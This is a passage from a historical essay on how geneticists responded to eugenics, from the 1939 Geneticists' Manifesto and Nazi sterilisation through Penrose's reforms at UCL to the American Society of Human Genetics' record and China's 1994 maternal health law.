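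The same mixture appears in the best-known collective document of the time, the Geneticists' Manifesto of 1939. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist then working in Edinburgh, drafted it in response to Nazi eugenics, and 22 others signed, according to Indiana University Libraries. They were attending, or connected with, the International Congress of Genetics in Edinburgh, which ended early because war was about to begin. The signatories rejected the doctrine that good genes belong to particular peoples and wanted an end to race prejudice. But they were answering the question "How could the world's population be improved most effectively genetically?", and Bodmer and colleagues quote their prediction that the average person could be raised nearly to the level of the best individuals then living "within a comparatively small number of generations". Fisher, who did not sign, never proposed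 anything on that scale.

The signatories thought that while people grew up in such unequal conditions, nobody could fairly judge their genetic worth, so they put economic and social reform first. This ruled out the Nazi programme but not selection, which they expected people to choose for themselves once society was fairer. The headline of Science News' *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists* (1939) left out the manifesto's anti-racism. The 23 signatories spoke for themselves, so the manifesto committed neither the congress nor any national society.

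### German geneticists and the sterilisation law

In Germany, human geneticists worked closely with the state. A law passed in July 1933 made sterilisation compulsory for certain groups from the start of 1934. *Modern Tendencies in Eugenics*, a post-war essay, lists these groups as people who had had an attack of one of the more common forms of insanity, people with hereditary physical defects or more than mild mental deficiency, and severe chronic alcoholics. They could avoid the operation only by staying in hospital until they were too old to have children.

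About 200 special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, decided who fell under the law. Doctors sterilised hundreds of thousands of people on the courts' orders. Experts on heredity helped at each stage. The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, who studied the inheritance of mental illness in Munich, co-wrote the official commentary that the courts used. The Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin, under Eugen Fischer, trained doctors in hereditary and racial science.

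Otmar von Verschuer, Fischer's protégé, became known for comparing identical with non-identical twins, a standard way of estimating how much heredity contributes to a trait. From 1935 he ran an institute in Frankfurt whose staff examined people for the courts, and in 1942 he succeeded Fischer in Berlin. His former student Josef Mengele collaborated with him while working as a doctor at Auschwitz, where Mengele experimented on prisoners.

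Haldane pointed out in his 1934 lecture that the law could do little even to achieve its own aims. It covered Huntington's disease, a fatal condition of the nervous system, which should have been one of the easiest targets because a single dominant gene causes it. But symptoms begin at about 35 on average, when most people have already had most of their children, so sterilising patients would reduce the disease only slightly. Eliminating it would mean preventing all the children of patients from having children, though half of them do not have the gene. Haldane reckoned that this would prevent three healthy births for each affected one. Mental deficiency had many causes, and he thought that preventing every affected person from having children would reduce the next generation's cases by no more than 20 per cent.

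### References for Verschuer

After the war, Verschuer wanted a professorship at the University of Frankfurt and wrote to colleagues abroad for references. Fisher had known him since 1938, and Verschuer had visited London in June 1939. In 1947 Fisher offered to vouch for him as a genuine man of science who was not "subversive to the peace of Europe".

In 1948 Fisher wrote a reference for Verschuer to the dean of the medical faculty. He wrote that it was Verschuer's "misfortune rather than his fault" that racial theory had been part of Nazi ideology, and that the Party had found it useful to support work of "unquestioned value" such as his. Fisher had no doubt that the Nazis had honestly meant to improve the German "racial stock", chiefly through "the elimination of manifest defectives". He believed that Verschuer "gave, as I should have done, his support to such a movement". He imagined that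 in other respects Verschuer had been an influence for "scientific sanity" in the drafting and application of the laws.

Muller, who in the same year became the first president of the American Society of Human Genetics, respected Verschuer's genetic research, including the twin studies, but declined to recommend him because of his Nazi associations. Richard Goldschmidt, whom the Nazis had driven from his post in Germany because he was Jewish, supported Verschuer and called him "a fine and sympathetic person". Fisher was therefore not alone in his support, but while Goldschmidt vouched for Verschuer's character and scholarship, Fisher also defended the movement's aims.

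Scholars disagree about what Fisher meant by "elimination", and the letter became important in the dispute over honouring him that began in 2020. The historian Sir Richard Evans, among others, reads the word as suggesting killing, or at least compulsory sterilisation or confinement. Bodmer and colleagues respond by pointing to Fisher's record on consent in Britain. They think he may naively have given Verschuer, a fellow geneticist, the benefit of the doubt at a time when few people knew of Verschuer's link to Mengele. But they find it strange that Fisher either ignored or did not know about the well-documented part that German geneticists had played in Nazi policy.

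Fisher seems less likely to have meant killing, because he had used "elimination" in the title of his 1924 article to mean the gradual fall in a condition when affected people have no children. But the German law was compulsory, and Fisher referred in his letter to "the drafting and administration of laws intended to this end", so he was writing about those laws rather than an ideal scheme of his own. Whatever he had wanted in Britain, he did not mention in the letter that the German patients had no choice, and he said that he would have supported the movement too.

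Aylward and colleagues add that his backing would have carried extra weight because he held the Cambridge chair of genetics and had been president of the Genetical Society from 1940 to 1943. In 1934 the Society had refused to let its committee speak about Nazi doctrine, but it could not stop a former president's office from adding weight to his private opinion. Verschuer did not get the Frankfurt chair, but the University of Münster made him professor of human genetics in 1951.

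### The UNESCO statements on race

UNESCO published a statement on race in 1950, largely in reaction to Nazi anti-Semitism. Most of its drafters were social scientists, including Ginsberg, whom Seligman had kept off his committee. They wrote that race was less a biological fact than a social myth, that the range of mental capacities was similar in all groups, and that biology supported an ethic of universal brotherhood. Geneticists and physical anthropologists complained that these claims went beyond the evidence. The Royal Anthropological Institute drew up a response, which it lists among its *Papers on Race and Race Relations*.

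UNESCO convened a second group in 1951, mostly of geneticists and physical anthropologists. Haldane was a member, and L. C. Dunn, the first president of the Genetics Society of America, reported on its work. Both men had presided over societies that declined to take a public position in the 1930s. The group removed the first statement's passage on brotherhood and replaced its claim that the groups' mental capacities were much the same. The new text said that available knowledge gave no basis for believing that groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. It allowed that some capacities might be more common in one group than in another, though nobody had proved this, and said that people vary at least as much within a group as between groups.

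UNESCO sent the text to other scientists and in 1952 published it with their objections as *The Race Concept*. The Race and Culture Committee had never presented a statement and the dissent from it so clearly.

Fisher wanted to reverse the conclusion about innate capacity, proposing that science gave "a firm basis for believing" that groups differ in it, since they "differ undoubtedly in a very large number of their genes". Muller and the fruit fly geneticist A. H. Sturtevant also thought that inherited mental differences between races were likely, though they gave more weight to the environment than Fisher did. Fisher's premise was correct, and it would be a coincidence if so many genetic differences had an average effect of exactly zero. But some variants would raise a trait and others would lower it, so their effects could largely cancel out. Nobody could tell from the premise how large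 any remaining gap would be or which group it would favour, and nobody had the evidence to work that out.

Fisher said that the real international problem was to learn to share the planet amicably "with persons of materially different nature", and that well-meant efforts to minimise the differences were obscuring it. In 1954 he returned to the subject in a letter to Ruggles Gates, the botanist who had helped to block Seligman's committee. He wrote that he was sorry about "propaganda in favour of miscegenation in North America", which he was sure could only do harm, and asked whether a country could not give all its citizens equal rights without pretending that they were equivalent.

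## Lionel Penrose and the removal of eugenics from University College London

Fisher gave up the Galton chair in 1943 and moved to Cambridge. Two years later UCL gave the chair to Lionel Penrose, a doctor who thought eugenics unscientific. Fisher disapproved of the appointment. Penrose (1898–1972) came from a Quaker family and served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He studied under Sigmund Freud in Vienna, then trained in medicine because he wanted to work on mental disorder. Haldane, by then a professor at UCL, had wanted him for the post. Kiladi, in *A historical perspective on Lionel Penrose*, explains that Haldane chose him because of Penrose's study of patients at Colchester, in Essex, in the 1930s.

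### The Colchester Survey

Penrose wrote in *Some Genetical Problems in Mental Deficiency* that most people thought of mental defect as a common abnormality that was fairly easy to understand and had simple causes. He tested that belief on 1,280 patients of the Royal Eastern Counties Institution, and the Medical Research Council published his report, *A Clinical and Genetic Study of 1,280 Cases of Mental Defect*, in 1938. According to a review from the time with the same title, over six years his staff visited each patient's family two or three times on average, assessed every relative they could find, and checked hospital and public records. Penrose still warned that the assessments were only approximate, whereas Goddard's field workers had been far more confident about relatives who were long dead.

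The staff judged 146 of the mothers and 49 of the fathers defective, which is 7.6 per cent of all the parents. That total does not refute the old theory, because if a single recessive variant caused every case and 1 per cent of people were affected, about 10 per cent of patients' parents should be affected too. But one gene could not easily explain how the rate varied with the severity of the patients' condition. It was 12.1 per cent among the parents of patients classed as "feeble-minded", the mildest grade, and only 2.7 per cent among the parents of "idiots", the period's term for the most severely disabled.

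At most 195 of the 1,280 patients, or 15 per cent, had a parent whom the staff judged defective, so sterilising such parents could have prevented no more than that share of the cases. This limit is three times the one Tredgold calculated in 1930, because he counted only parents with certificates. To prevent that many cases, doctors would have had to identify all of those parents before they had children, and would also have prevented the births of their unaffected children.

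Penrose then sorted the patients by clinical condition and found no common cause. Six conditions looked recessive and three looked dominant. One of his tests for a recessive condition was to check how often the patients' parents were cousins, since cousins share grandparents and are more likely to carry the same rare variant. Congenital syphilis, an infection passed from mother to child, could damage the brain whatever the child's genes. Down's syndrome became more likely as mothers got older.

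A large group of patients remained with no evident specific condition, and their relatives were more often defective than those of the other patients. Penrose thought the most likely explanation was a combination of factors. Mair (2022), in *Reception of Lionel Penrose’s Study on “Mental Deficiency” in 1930s Britain*, draws on Penrose's first draft, in which he pointed out that identical twins could differ in mental grade. He also noted that officials could certify people as "feeble-minded" for failing to cope socially even if their intelligence was within normal limits.

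Medical journals had already praised his earlier books, and *Nature* welcomed "a sane account of sterilisation". The Eugenics Society mostly kept its aims, although Mair reports that Julian Huxley told its members in 1936 that they should equalise the social environment before comparing classes.

### Fisher's method against Fisher's conclusion

Fisher had shown in 1918 how to divide a trait's variance among its causes, and had concluded that the environment mattered very little. Penrose applied the same method to intelligence. By the late 1940s researchers had found correlations of about 0.5 between parents and children, and between siblings. The simplest version of Fisher's theory gives a correlation of 0.5 for both if genes account for all the variation. Yet Aylward and colleagues quote Penrose as saying that the figures were "nowhere near" what a theory of many additive genes predicts.

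The likely reason is marriage. The prediction of 0.5 assumes that couples form at random, but husbands and wives tend to have similar test scores. If their scores correlate at m, and additive genes account for a share h² of the variance, then:

expected correlation between parent and child = h² × (1 + m) / 2

Suppose the correlation between spouses, m, is 0.5. If genes accounted for all the variation, parents and children should correlate at 0.75. The observed correlation of 0.5 implies that genes account for only about two-thirds of the variation.

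Recessive variants also lower the correlation, so a hereditarian could answer that the shortfall need not be environmental. Penrose accepted that they explained some of it, but the recessive variants known to cause mental defect were rare, and geneticists generally believed that the common genes behind ordinary differences were additive. He also pointed out that siblings resemble each other partly because they share a home, so the purely genetic correlations were probably lower than the observed ones.

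Penrose concluded that a slight improvement in the environment could easily outweigh the genetic effect of some classes having more children than others. Suppose people with low intelligence test scores had larger families, so that the average parent, counted once for each child, scored one point below the population's average. If two-thirds of the variation in scores were genetic, the next generation would score two-thirds of a point lower, and modestly better schools could make up the difference. Scottish researchers tested the country's 11-year-olds in 1932 and 1947, and the average score rose by about two points, although many eugenicists had expected it to fall.

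Fisher's answer to this was that only changes in who had children could improve a population permanently, whereas each generation has to pay for its own schools. Penrose's calculation does not refute that, but it shows that the decline eugenicists feared was small and slow, and that they had mistaken much of the family resemblance for heredity.

### A recessive condition worked through

In his inaugural lecture at UCL, *Phenylketonuria*, Penrose (1946) discussed a condition that really was recessive. People with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is part of the protein in food, and every patient then known had an intellectual disability. A few drops of ferric chloride turn their urine a deep bluish-green, so doctors could diagnose the condition without judging anyone's character.

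Penrose excluded the patient through whom each family was identified, a correction missing from much of the American eugenicists' work. Of the remaining siblings, 129 were affected and 509 were not, so about one in five were affected. Mendel's theory predicts one in four. Penrose called his result very close to that because he had divided by the unaffected siblings instead of by all of them. Affected children who died before anyone tested them could account for the shortfall.

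About 1 person in 50,000 in Britain had phenylketonuria. This meant that about 1 in 223 copies of the gene were the variant that causes it, and that roughly 1 person in 100 was a carrier. Sterilising the patients would achieve almost nothing, since patients had become parents in only three families among more than 500 reported cases. Sterilising the carriers, if anybody could find them, would mean operating on 1 per cent of the healthy population, and Penrose said that "only a lunatic would advocate such a procedure."

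He was just as practical about relatives who asked for advice. A patient's healthy brother has a two in three chance of being a carrier, and an unrelated wife has a chance of about 1 in 100. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of being affected, so the risk for each of the couple's children is about 1 in 600. Penrose did not think this was a reason to discourage the marriage.

Penrose accepted some attempts to influence who has children with whom. He said that medicine could reduce the condition by preventing marriages between cousins in affected families, and "ultimately by preventing all matings of two carriers". This is eugenics on a broad definition. But his aim was to spare particular children an illness, and he accepted that the policy would make the variant slightly more common, because fewer copies would be lost through patients who had no children.

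In the same lecture Penrose doubted that anything like a cure for phenylketonuria was possible. Within a decade doctors were treating it with a diet low in phenylalanine, which prevents most of the disability if it starts soon after birth. As he had argued in general terms, a wholly inherited condition can still respond to a change in the environment.

### Taking the word off the door

At first Penrose could not change his own job title. He avoided notepaper headed "Department of Eugenics", and by 1958 his letters carried only the name of the Galton Laboratory and the college. From 1945 he taught a postgraduate course called "Eugenics", which became "Human Genetics" in 1952–53.

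He had more freedom with the *Annals of Eugenics*, because the Galton professor edited it. Pearson had given the journal the subtitle *A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems*. Fisher had changed this to a phrase about the genetic study of human populations, and Penrose changed it to *A Journal of Human Genetics*. In 1954 he replaced the main title with *Annals of Human Genetics*. He explained blandly in an editorial note that the journal now consisted almost entirely of human genetics, and "it seems logical to recognise this trend by the alteration of the title". He was blunter in a lunchtime lecture to the college that March, when he asked why UCL still kept the word "eugenics" above its doors.

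The title of the chair was much harder to change. Galton had asked for it in his bequest of 1911, and the University of London's lawyers advised that dropping "Eugenics" would break the agreement and forfeit the money. Officials also feared that future donors would lose trust in the university. Joe Cain warns in *Lionel Penrose on Eugenics and anti-Eugenics at UCL* against taking this delay as support for eugenics. Cain served on UCL's inquiry into its history of eugenics and wrote partly to defend Penrose against the final report by the inquiry's chair, which he accuses of innuendo. The inquiry's minutes from 2019 record that "institutional support for eugenics was brought to an end under Penrose".

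Haldane's departure in 1957 made Penrose head of the Department of Eugenics, Biometry and Genetics, and the college's provost, Ifor Evans, supported him. Penrose needed nearly twenty years to get the chair and the department renamed. Wellcome Collection's *L. S. Penrose Papers*, a guide to his archive, dates the renaming of the chair to 1963, two years before he retired. Aylward and colleagues give the same year for the department's change of name to Human Genetics and Biometry, while Cain gives 1964 and adds that the university split off a separate department of animal genetics.

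Well before the names changed, the laboratory under Penrose had moved from pedigrees and statistical surveys to medical and biological research. Human geneticists came from abroad to train there. Penrose also continued to criticise eugenicists directly. In 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that if fitness means leaving descendants, then "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". Two years later its general secretary, Blacker, wrote to Fisher that Penrose's "pronouncements now constitute just about our most serious problem".

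### The eugenics societies change their names

The British and American eugenics societies took longer to drop the word:

| Old name | New name | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Eugenics* (UCL) | *Annals of Human Genetics* | 1954 |
| Galton chair of Eugenics (UCL) | Galton chair of Human Genetics | 1963 |
| *Eugenics Quarterly* (American society) | *Social Biology* | 1969 |
| *The Eugenics Review* (British society) | *Journal of Biosocial Science* | 1969 |
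| American Eugenics Society | Society for the Study of Social Biology | early 1970s |
| Eugenics Society (Britain) | Galton Institute | 1989 |

In Britain the society's activities had changed long before its name. After Parliament rejected its sterilisation bill in 1931, the society gradually turned from campaigning to supporting research on population. Fisher left its council in 1941, partly because he thought its leaders ignored scientific advice. But the leaders kept their eugenic aims, and in the late 1950s Blacker proposed that the society pursue them by less obvious means, which he called "crypto-eugenics". The society later increased its support for family planning organisations.

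In 1954, the year Penrose removed the word "eugenics" from his journal's title, the American society replaced *Eugenical News*, a newsletter it had taken over from the Eugenics Record Office, with *Eugenics Quarterly*. Frederick Osborn, who had led the society for many years, later explained why it gave up the eugenic name. He thought that measures such as birth control and abortion had eugenic benefits, and that people would accept them more readily without a eugenic label. The journal published a good deal of ordinary research on population, and Osborn had long opposed the racism of the society's early years. By his own account, though, the society changed the name partly to advance its eugenic aim, whereas Penrose had wanted to abandon both the name and the aim.

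### Whether better science ended eugenics

Textbook authors and geneticists often say that eugenics collapsed because genetics matured, and Penrose's career can make this account seem right. Paul suggests that they like the account because, in it, eugenics is a technical mistake that scientists have already corrected.

Her first objection concerns dates. Pearson suggested in 1904 that many factors together might produce continuous traits, and by 1910 Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States had shown how. By 1918 the Hardy–Weinberg rule, Punnett's calculation and Fisher's paper on correlation had also appeared. Eugenics stayed respectable for decades afterwards, and compulsory sterilisation laws spread in the 1930s. The findings did not turn the discoverers against eugenics either, since Nilsson-Ehle, East, Pearson and Punnett were all eugenicists, as was Heron,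 who had exposed the faults of the American pedigrees.

Some scientists still promoted eugenics after the war. In 1952 Hans Nachtsheim, a German geneticist, tried to revive the Nazi sterilisation law. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists including Muller, Francis Crick and Linus Pauling called for some control of human reproduction. They worried that medicine was keeping people with harmful genes alive to have children, and that fallout from nuclear tests was adding new mutations. No discovery in genetics explains why such proposals came back, or why they had fallen into disrepute by the mid-1970s.

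The Norwegian historian Nils Roll-Hansen disagrees. As Paul reports his view, eugenic thinking declined in the 1940s and 1950s largely because growing knowledge of human heredity showed how inefficient selection was. He accepts that the post-war emphasis on individual rights also mattered, and argues that a discovery can take a long time to affect practice. Paul agrees about the delay, but adds that a historian who doesn't say in advance how long to wait can always choose an end date that suits the theory.

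Penrose's work is some of the best evidence for Roll-Hansen's view. It came later than the discoveries on Paul's list, and it replaced an assumption about "feeble-mindedness" with observations of families shortly before eugenics lost its standing. But Penrose had already called the case for sterilisation fallacious in 1933, early in his research at Colchester, and Fisher did not change his mind when the results came out.

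Paul also questions her own evidence as a statistician would. She had mostly studied famous geneticists, who may not represent doctors, social workers or the public. By the 1970s bioethicists had replaced scientists as the usual spokesmen on genetics, so what looks like a change in public values may partly reflect a change in who was speaking. Sterilisation laws may be a poor measure of belief in heredity, because many supporters only wanted to empty expensive institutions and thought the patients would make bad parents whatever the cause of their condition. The national movements also influenced one another, so they are not independent tests.

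Her own explanation, the campaigns for civil rights, patients' rights and women's rights, fits the dates in the United States but not at UCL, where Penrose had finished most of his reforms before those campaigns had much influence. The historian Pauline Mazumdar, quoted in *Is routine prenatal screening and testing fundamentally incompatible with a commitment to reproductive choice?*, offers an explanation specific to Britain. She argues that British eugenicists had based their case on the existence of a pauper class, which welfare and economic growth removed after the war.

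Science may still have mattered in combination with these changes. Paul points out that in the 1920s most people who understood the Hardy–Weinberg rule took it as a reason to extend eugenics to hidden carriers, while by the 1970s the same rule seemed to prove that eugenics was futile. Punnett and Penrose had already drawn different conclusions from it. Both calculated that carriers vastly outnumber patients. Punnett wanted to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction. Penrose also hoped for a test to identify them, but he spoke only of preventing two carriers from having children together, and he thought it unfair to decide which carriers could become parents.

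## The American Society of Human Genetics, from silence to apology

Human geneticists in the United States founded the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) in 1948, while Penrose was removing the word "eugenics" from his journal and notepaper. At the time, some of their colleagues thought human heredity too controversial to study because eugenicists had used it to justify their programme. According to *Facing Our History* (2023), ASHG's report on an inquiry into its own past, the founders hoped that sound research would restore the field's credibility.

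Nine presidents of the American Society of Human Genetics also served at some time as president or director of the American Eugenics Society. Three of them (Laurence Snyder, Clarence Oliver and Bentley Glass) held posts in both societies at once. In 1953 the two societies held a joint symposium on genetics and intelligence.

By 1955 Osborn had turned the American Eugenics Society away from the racism of its early years, so holding a post in it did not mean the same thing as in 1930. Glass, for example, rejected claims that Black people were inferior and supported desegregation, though he still thought eugenics could improve human heredity. The ASHG presidents' proposals are better evidence of their views than their posts in the eugenics society. Lee Dice, president in 1951, wanted sterilisation to be voluntary except in "the most extreme cases of irresponsibility". Curt Stern, president in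 1957, thought that people with serious hereditary defects who refused advice not to have children should be confined or sterilised by force.

Franz Kallmann, president in 1952, went further. He had studied schizophrenia in Munich under Ernst Rüdin, who later helped write the commentary on the Nazi sterilisation law, and he left Germany in 1936 because of his Jewish ancestry. He wanted compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and for relatives who had no symptoms. He believed the condition was recessive, so he followed Punnett's 1917 reasoning that eugenicists would have to reach the carriers. Even on his own theory, one in three of the healthy siblings of a patient with two carrier parents would not have the variant.

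Claude Nash Herndon advised North Carolina's eugenics programme and performed involuntary sterilisations for it. The state sterilised about 7,600 people and was one of the few to perform more sterilisations after the war than before. It let welfare officials nominate people for the operation, and in the 1960s Black women made up 60 per cent of those sterilised. Herndon also pressed the society to name its highest honour after his mentor, William Allan, who had promoted sterilisation and regarded disabled people as a cost to the state.

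### Muller's load of mutations

The society's first president was Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. In the first issue of its journal, he criticised eugenicists for "translating biological prejudice into action". His 1949 presidential address, which the journal published the next year as *Our load of mutations*, nevertheless ended with a eugenic proposal.

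The argument starts from a balance. Mutation keeps adding harmful variants to a population, and selection keeps removing them because people who have them leave fewer children. Let u be the share of ordinary copies of a gene that mutate in each generation, and t the share of harmful copies that disappear in each generation. The frequency of the harmful variant, q, stops changing when gains equal losses:

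q = u / t

If u is 1 in 100,000 and t is 1 in 50, the variant settles at 1 copy in 2,000. If medicine then helps affected people survive and have children, so that t falls to 1 in 100, the variant will rise to 1 copy in 1,000. Selection then removes as many copies per generation as before, but twice as many people have the variant. Muller feared that better medicine and more radiation would together raise the load until it destroyed the human race as we know it.

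The reasoning about this balance is sound, but the balance shifts very slowly. When selection removes 1 in 100 copies of a harmful variant each generation, a copy lasts about 100 generations on average, or some 2,700 years. A variant may also become less harmful when doctors learn to treat its effects, as they soon did for phenylketonuria.

Resta and Paul explain in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past* that Muller's remedy was for the 3 per cent of the population with the most harmful variants to refrain voluntarily from having children. Nobody in 1949 could count a person's harmful variants, so nobody could have identified these people.

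Muller had held eugenic ideas for decades. In *Out of the Night*, written in 1925 and published in 1935, he proposed inseminating large numbers of women with the sperm of men of superior intellect and character. He moved to the Soviet Union in 1934, failed to interest Stalin in the scheme and had to flee. In the 1960s he revived a version of it under the name "germinal choice", to stress that it would be voluntary. In a 1932 paper he attacked other eugenicists for assuming that the dominant classes and races were genetically superior, but he also wrote, "That imbeciles should be sterilized is of course unquestionable."

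### A committee that would not make statements

In the mid-1960s William Shockley, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, began to argue that Black Americans were less intelligent because of "bad heredity". The society's leaders discussed a response at their 1964 business meeting but decided against one because they doubted that the members would agree and thought there was too little unbiased literature on race and intelligence. Haldane had also worried about a divided membership in 1934.

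The society created a Social Issues Committee in 1967, mainly because its leaders were annoyed that states had made phenylketonuria testing of newborns compulsory without consulting geneticists. Answering people like Shockley was not its main purpose. The committee's first project was to help improve the testing programmes behind the scenes. It decided not to issue position statements or recommend policies on the society's behalf, and left ethical questions to each member's conscience. Its members were mindful of the controversy over abortion and worried that the public still associated human genetics with eugenics. Bateson had kept out of politics for a similar reason, and Salaman had complained in 1930 about the result.

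#### Race and intelligence

The committee lapsed in 1968, but the society revived it the next year after the psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article on IQ and schooling. Jensen concluded that programmes to raise the IQ of poor children had failed and that genes probably explained part of the gap of about 15 points between the average scores of Black and white Americans. He relied on an estimate that the heritability of IQ among white people was about 80 per cent. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences.

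Segregation and job discrimination affected nearly all Black families and no white ones, so a study of white families could not measure their effect. A defender of Jensen could still use such a study to argue that the environment is unlikely to explain the whole gap in IQ scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. If the environment accounts for 20 per cent of that, its share is 45, which is a standard deviation of 6.7 points. To produce a gap of 15 points by itself, the average Black child's environment would have to be more than two standard deviations worse than the average white child's. That looks implausible only if the environments of the two groups differ in the same ways as the environments of white families differ from one another.

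The committee was unsure whether to take up the subject. Its agenda for October 1969 included the question "Should Jensen report be considered by us?" The members disliked his methods, but they issued no statement because they "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". That was true, but the society could have said that his evidence did not establish his conclusion. UNESCO's drafters had used similar wording in 1951, and one of them, L. C. Dunn, had since been the society's president.

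Individuals replied instead. Walter Bodmer, the former student of Fisher's who later defended him, was to write an answer with Luca Cavalli-Sforza, according to the committee's minutes (ASHG, 1970). James Neel, Curt Stern and James Crow had already published an article in *Science* on the heritability of complex traits, and Neel had led a National Academy of Sciences statement against Shockley. So the society had members who could have drafted a statement. Meanwhile, opponents of school integration were using Jensen's work, and in 1970 he testified beside them before Congress. In 1974 he spoke on a panel about heritability at the society's annual meeting.

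The Genetics Society of America had failed to agree on a statement against Nazi doctrine in the 1930s, but it did agree on one about genetics and IQ. Echols, Nance and colleagues drafted the resolution in the mid-1970s and asked the members to judge the text. They warned that people were again proposing to sterilise the "unfit" and that earlier eugenicists had done great social damage with faulty science. Richardson's motion had failed because it would have given his committee authority over any question of heredity. Asking members to judge a specific text avoided that problem.

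#### Men with an extra Y chromosome

In 1965 the geneticist Patricia Jacobs and her colleagues reported that men with an extra Y chromosome were unusually common in an institution for offenders. They called the paper "Aggressive behaviour, mental sub-normality and the XYY male", although they had found XYY men less violent than the other inmates. Jacobs said in 1982 that she should not have used those words.

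Even a strong over-representation is little help in predicting what will happen to any one boy. Suppose that 1 man in 2,000 is in such an institution and that XYY men are 20 times as likely to be there as other men. About 1 per cent of XYY men would then be inmates.

Researchers in Maryland nevertheless began to screen children, hoping to confirm the link. At a Johns Hopkins day-care centre, where 95 per cent of the children were Black, they tested blood left over from anaemia tests without telling the parents. In juvenile detention centres, where 75 per cent were Black, they gave guardians consent forms, but the forms did not explain the theory about crime or what a result could mean in court. Critics also feared that the researchers were passing results to the correctional agencies. After complaints from the American Civil Liberties Union, the researchers stopped for almost two months and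 wrote better forms, which still did not promise confidentiality.

This was close to coercive classification, since the authorities holding the boys could have used a chromosome count against them. At the society's 1975 meeting in Baltimore, its president, John Hamerton, spoke about XYY research. He acknowledged that there was little evidence for calling XYY men deviant. He also cited the work of the Maryland project's director and its funder, but did not discuss how they had treated the children.

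#### Sickle cell screening

Sickle cell disease is a painful and dangerous blood disorder that affects people who inherit an abnormal haemoglobin variant from both parents. People with one copy have sickle cell trait and are usually healthy. In the early 1970s many American states passed screening laws aimed at Black people, and some of these laws required tests that could not tell the trait from the disease.

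The Hardy–Weinberg proportions show how serious that mistake was. If 1 person in 12 has the trait, the variant makes up about 4.4 per cent of all copies of the gene, and only about 1 person in 530 has the disease. Positive results would come from 44 healthy carriers for every patient. Insurers, employers and the armed services turned away people with the trait, and many of the laws did not guarantee confidentiality or genetic counselling. Unlike in Punnett's day, a simple blood test could identify carriers, and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had helped to discover the cause of the disease, had proposed marking them on the forehead and restricting their marriages.

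In March 1970 the committee decided that screening needed no further attention from it and could be left to the National Academy of Sciences. Robert Murray, one of its few Black members, took part in that decision. In 1972 he wrote to the society's president that geneticists "must share part of the responsibility" for the harm if they did not take a public stand. Other members also wanted the society to speak out, and it reorganised the committee in 1973.

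The society spoke more often afterwards, though not always on race. It opposed sex testing of athletes and campaigned for years for the 2008 law that bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. When *The Bell Curve* renewed Jensen's argument in 1994, the society declined to endorse a rebuttal by a government advisory group because it felt it did not understand the book's methods well enough. Its journal printed the rebuttal in 1996. In 2007 the society condemned James Watson's remarks about the intelligence of Africans, after he had apologised.

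### China's law and the Beijing congress

In the 1990s geneticists had to decide how to respond to a coercive law in China. The country's legislature adopted the Maternal and Infant Health Care Law on 27 October 1994, and it took effect on 1 June 1995. One of the law's stated aims was "improving the quality of the newborn population" (National People's Congress, 1994). Officials had been drafting it since 1986, and The Independent's *China adopts law to 'improve' babies* described it as a diluted version of a eugenics bill that had caused an international outcry a year earlier.

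*Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* identifies articles 10 and 18 as the ones foreign critics objected to. Under article 10, if a couple's compulsory premarital examination revealed a serious genetic disease that doctors thought made having children inadvisable, the couple could marry only if they agreed to long-term contraception or sterilisation. Article 18 told doctors to advise an abortion when a fetus had a serious genetic disease or defect. Another article required the patient's signed consent to any operation, or a guardian's if the patient could not give it. So the law did not force anyone to have surgery, but a couple who refused both contraception and sterilisation could not marry. British local authorities had recommended much the same choice in 1930 for people leaving institutions.

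The official news agency, Xinhua, said that the law could have prevented the births of more than 10 million disabled people if it had existed when their parents married. No one could have known this, because many disabilities are not inherited, and most people with recessive conditions have healthy parents who would have passed an examination at the time.

Part of the quarrel was about translation. The Chinese word *yousheng* means roughly "healthy birth", and *Chinese people's attitudes towards genetic diseases and children with handicaps* accepts "eugenics" as a translation but distinguishes the idea from American and German eugenics. The distinction matters when judging the motives of Chinese doctors, many of whom wanted healthier babies, but it does not remove the condition on marriage.

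Geneticists were due to hold their international congress in Beijing in 1998. According to Takebe, in *Human Genetics and Bioethics in China*, the international federation suggested moving it, then agreed to keep it there when China accepted sessions on the law. Many invited speakers declined. The British, Dutch and Argentine genetics societies boycotted the congress. The British society's members had voted in 1934 against letting their committee speak in the press about heredity.

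Other geneticists thought that attending would do more good. In Canada, MacLeod and Fraser suggested in *Forget cloning sheep and pay attention to China* that "perhaps it is time for the referee to call a time-out". F. Clarke Fraser was one of the nine ASHG presidents who had held posts in the American Eugenics Society. About 150 scientists attended a two-hour workshop in Beijing on the science and ethics of eugenics. Several left persuaded that the law was milder than it had seemed and that nobody was enforcing it, but a workshop in the capital was a poor way to find out what local officials did. The congress closed with an eight-point declaration that did not mention China but opposed using genetic technology "as a tool of public policy or coercion", as the South China Morning Post noted in *Genetics seminar ends with criticism*.

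ASHG did not join the boycott of the congress. In February 1999, six months after it, the society's board published its first formal statement on eugenics. The board deplored laws and "any other coercive effort intended to restrict reproductive freedom" on the basis of the genetic characteristics of parents or children. Article 10 and the policies that Stern and Kallmann had supported both fit that description.

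China later removed the main means of enforcing article 10, though the article itself remained in the law. From October 2003, couples no longer needed a medical certificate to register a marriage. Officials wanted to simplify registration and treat marriage more as a private matter, and in many places the examination had become a formality. The proportion of couples who had one collapsed, and local governments, worried about birth defects, began to offer free voluntary examinations. An older law had banned people with certain diseases from marrying. Since 2021 the Civil Code has instead required them to tell their partner, who can ask a court to annul the marriage if the illness was hidden. Foreign criticism may have helped bring about these changes, but the reasons officials gave were domestic.

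### The 2023 report and apology

In June 2020 Robert Resta, a genetic counsellor, asked the society's members in *A Selective Amnesia* (The DNA Exchange, 2020) whether they wanted an award named after someone who had pushed for eugenic sterilisation. That year the board approved a review of the society's history, and work began in 2021.

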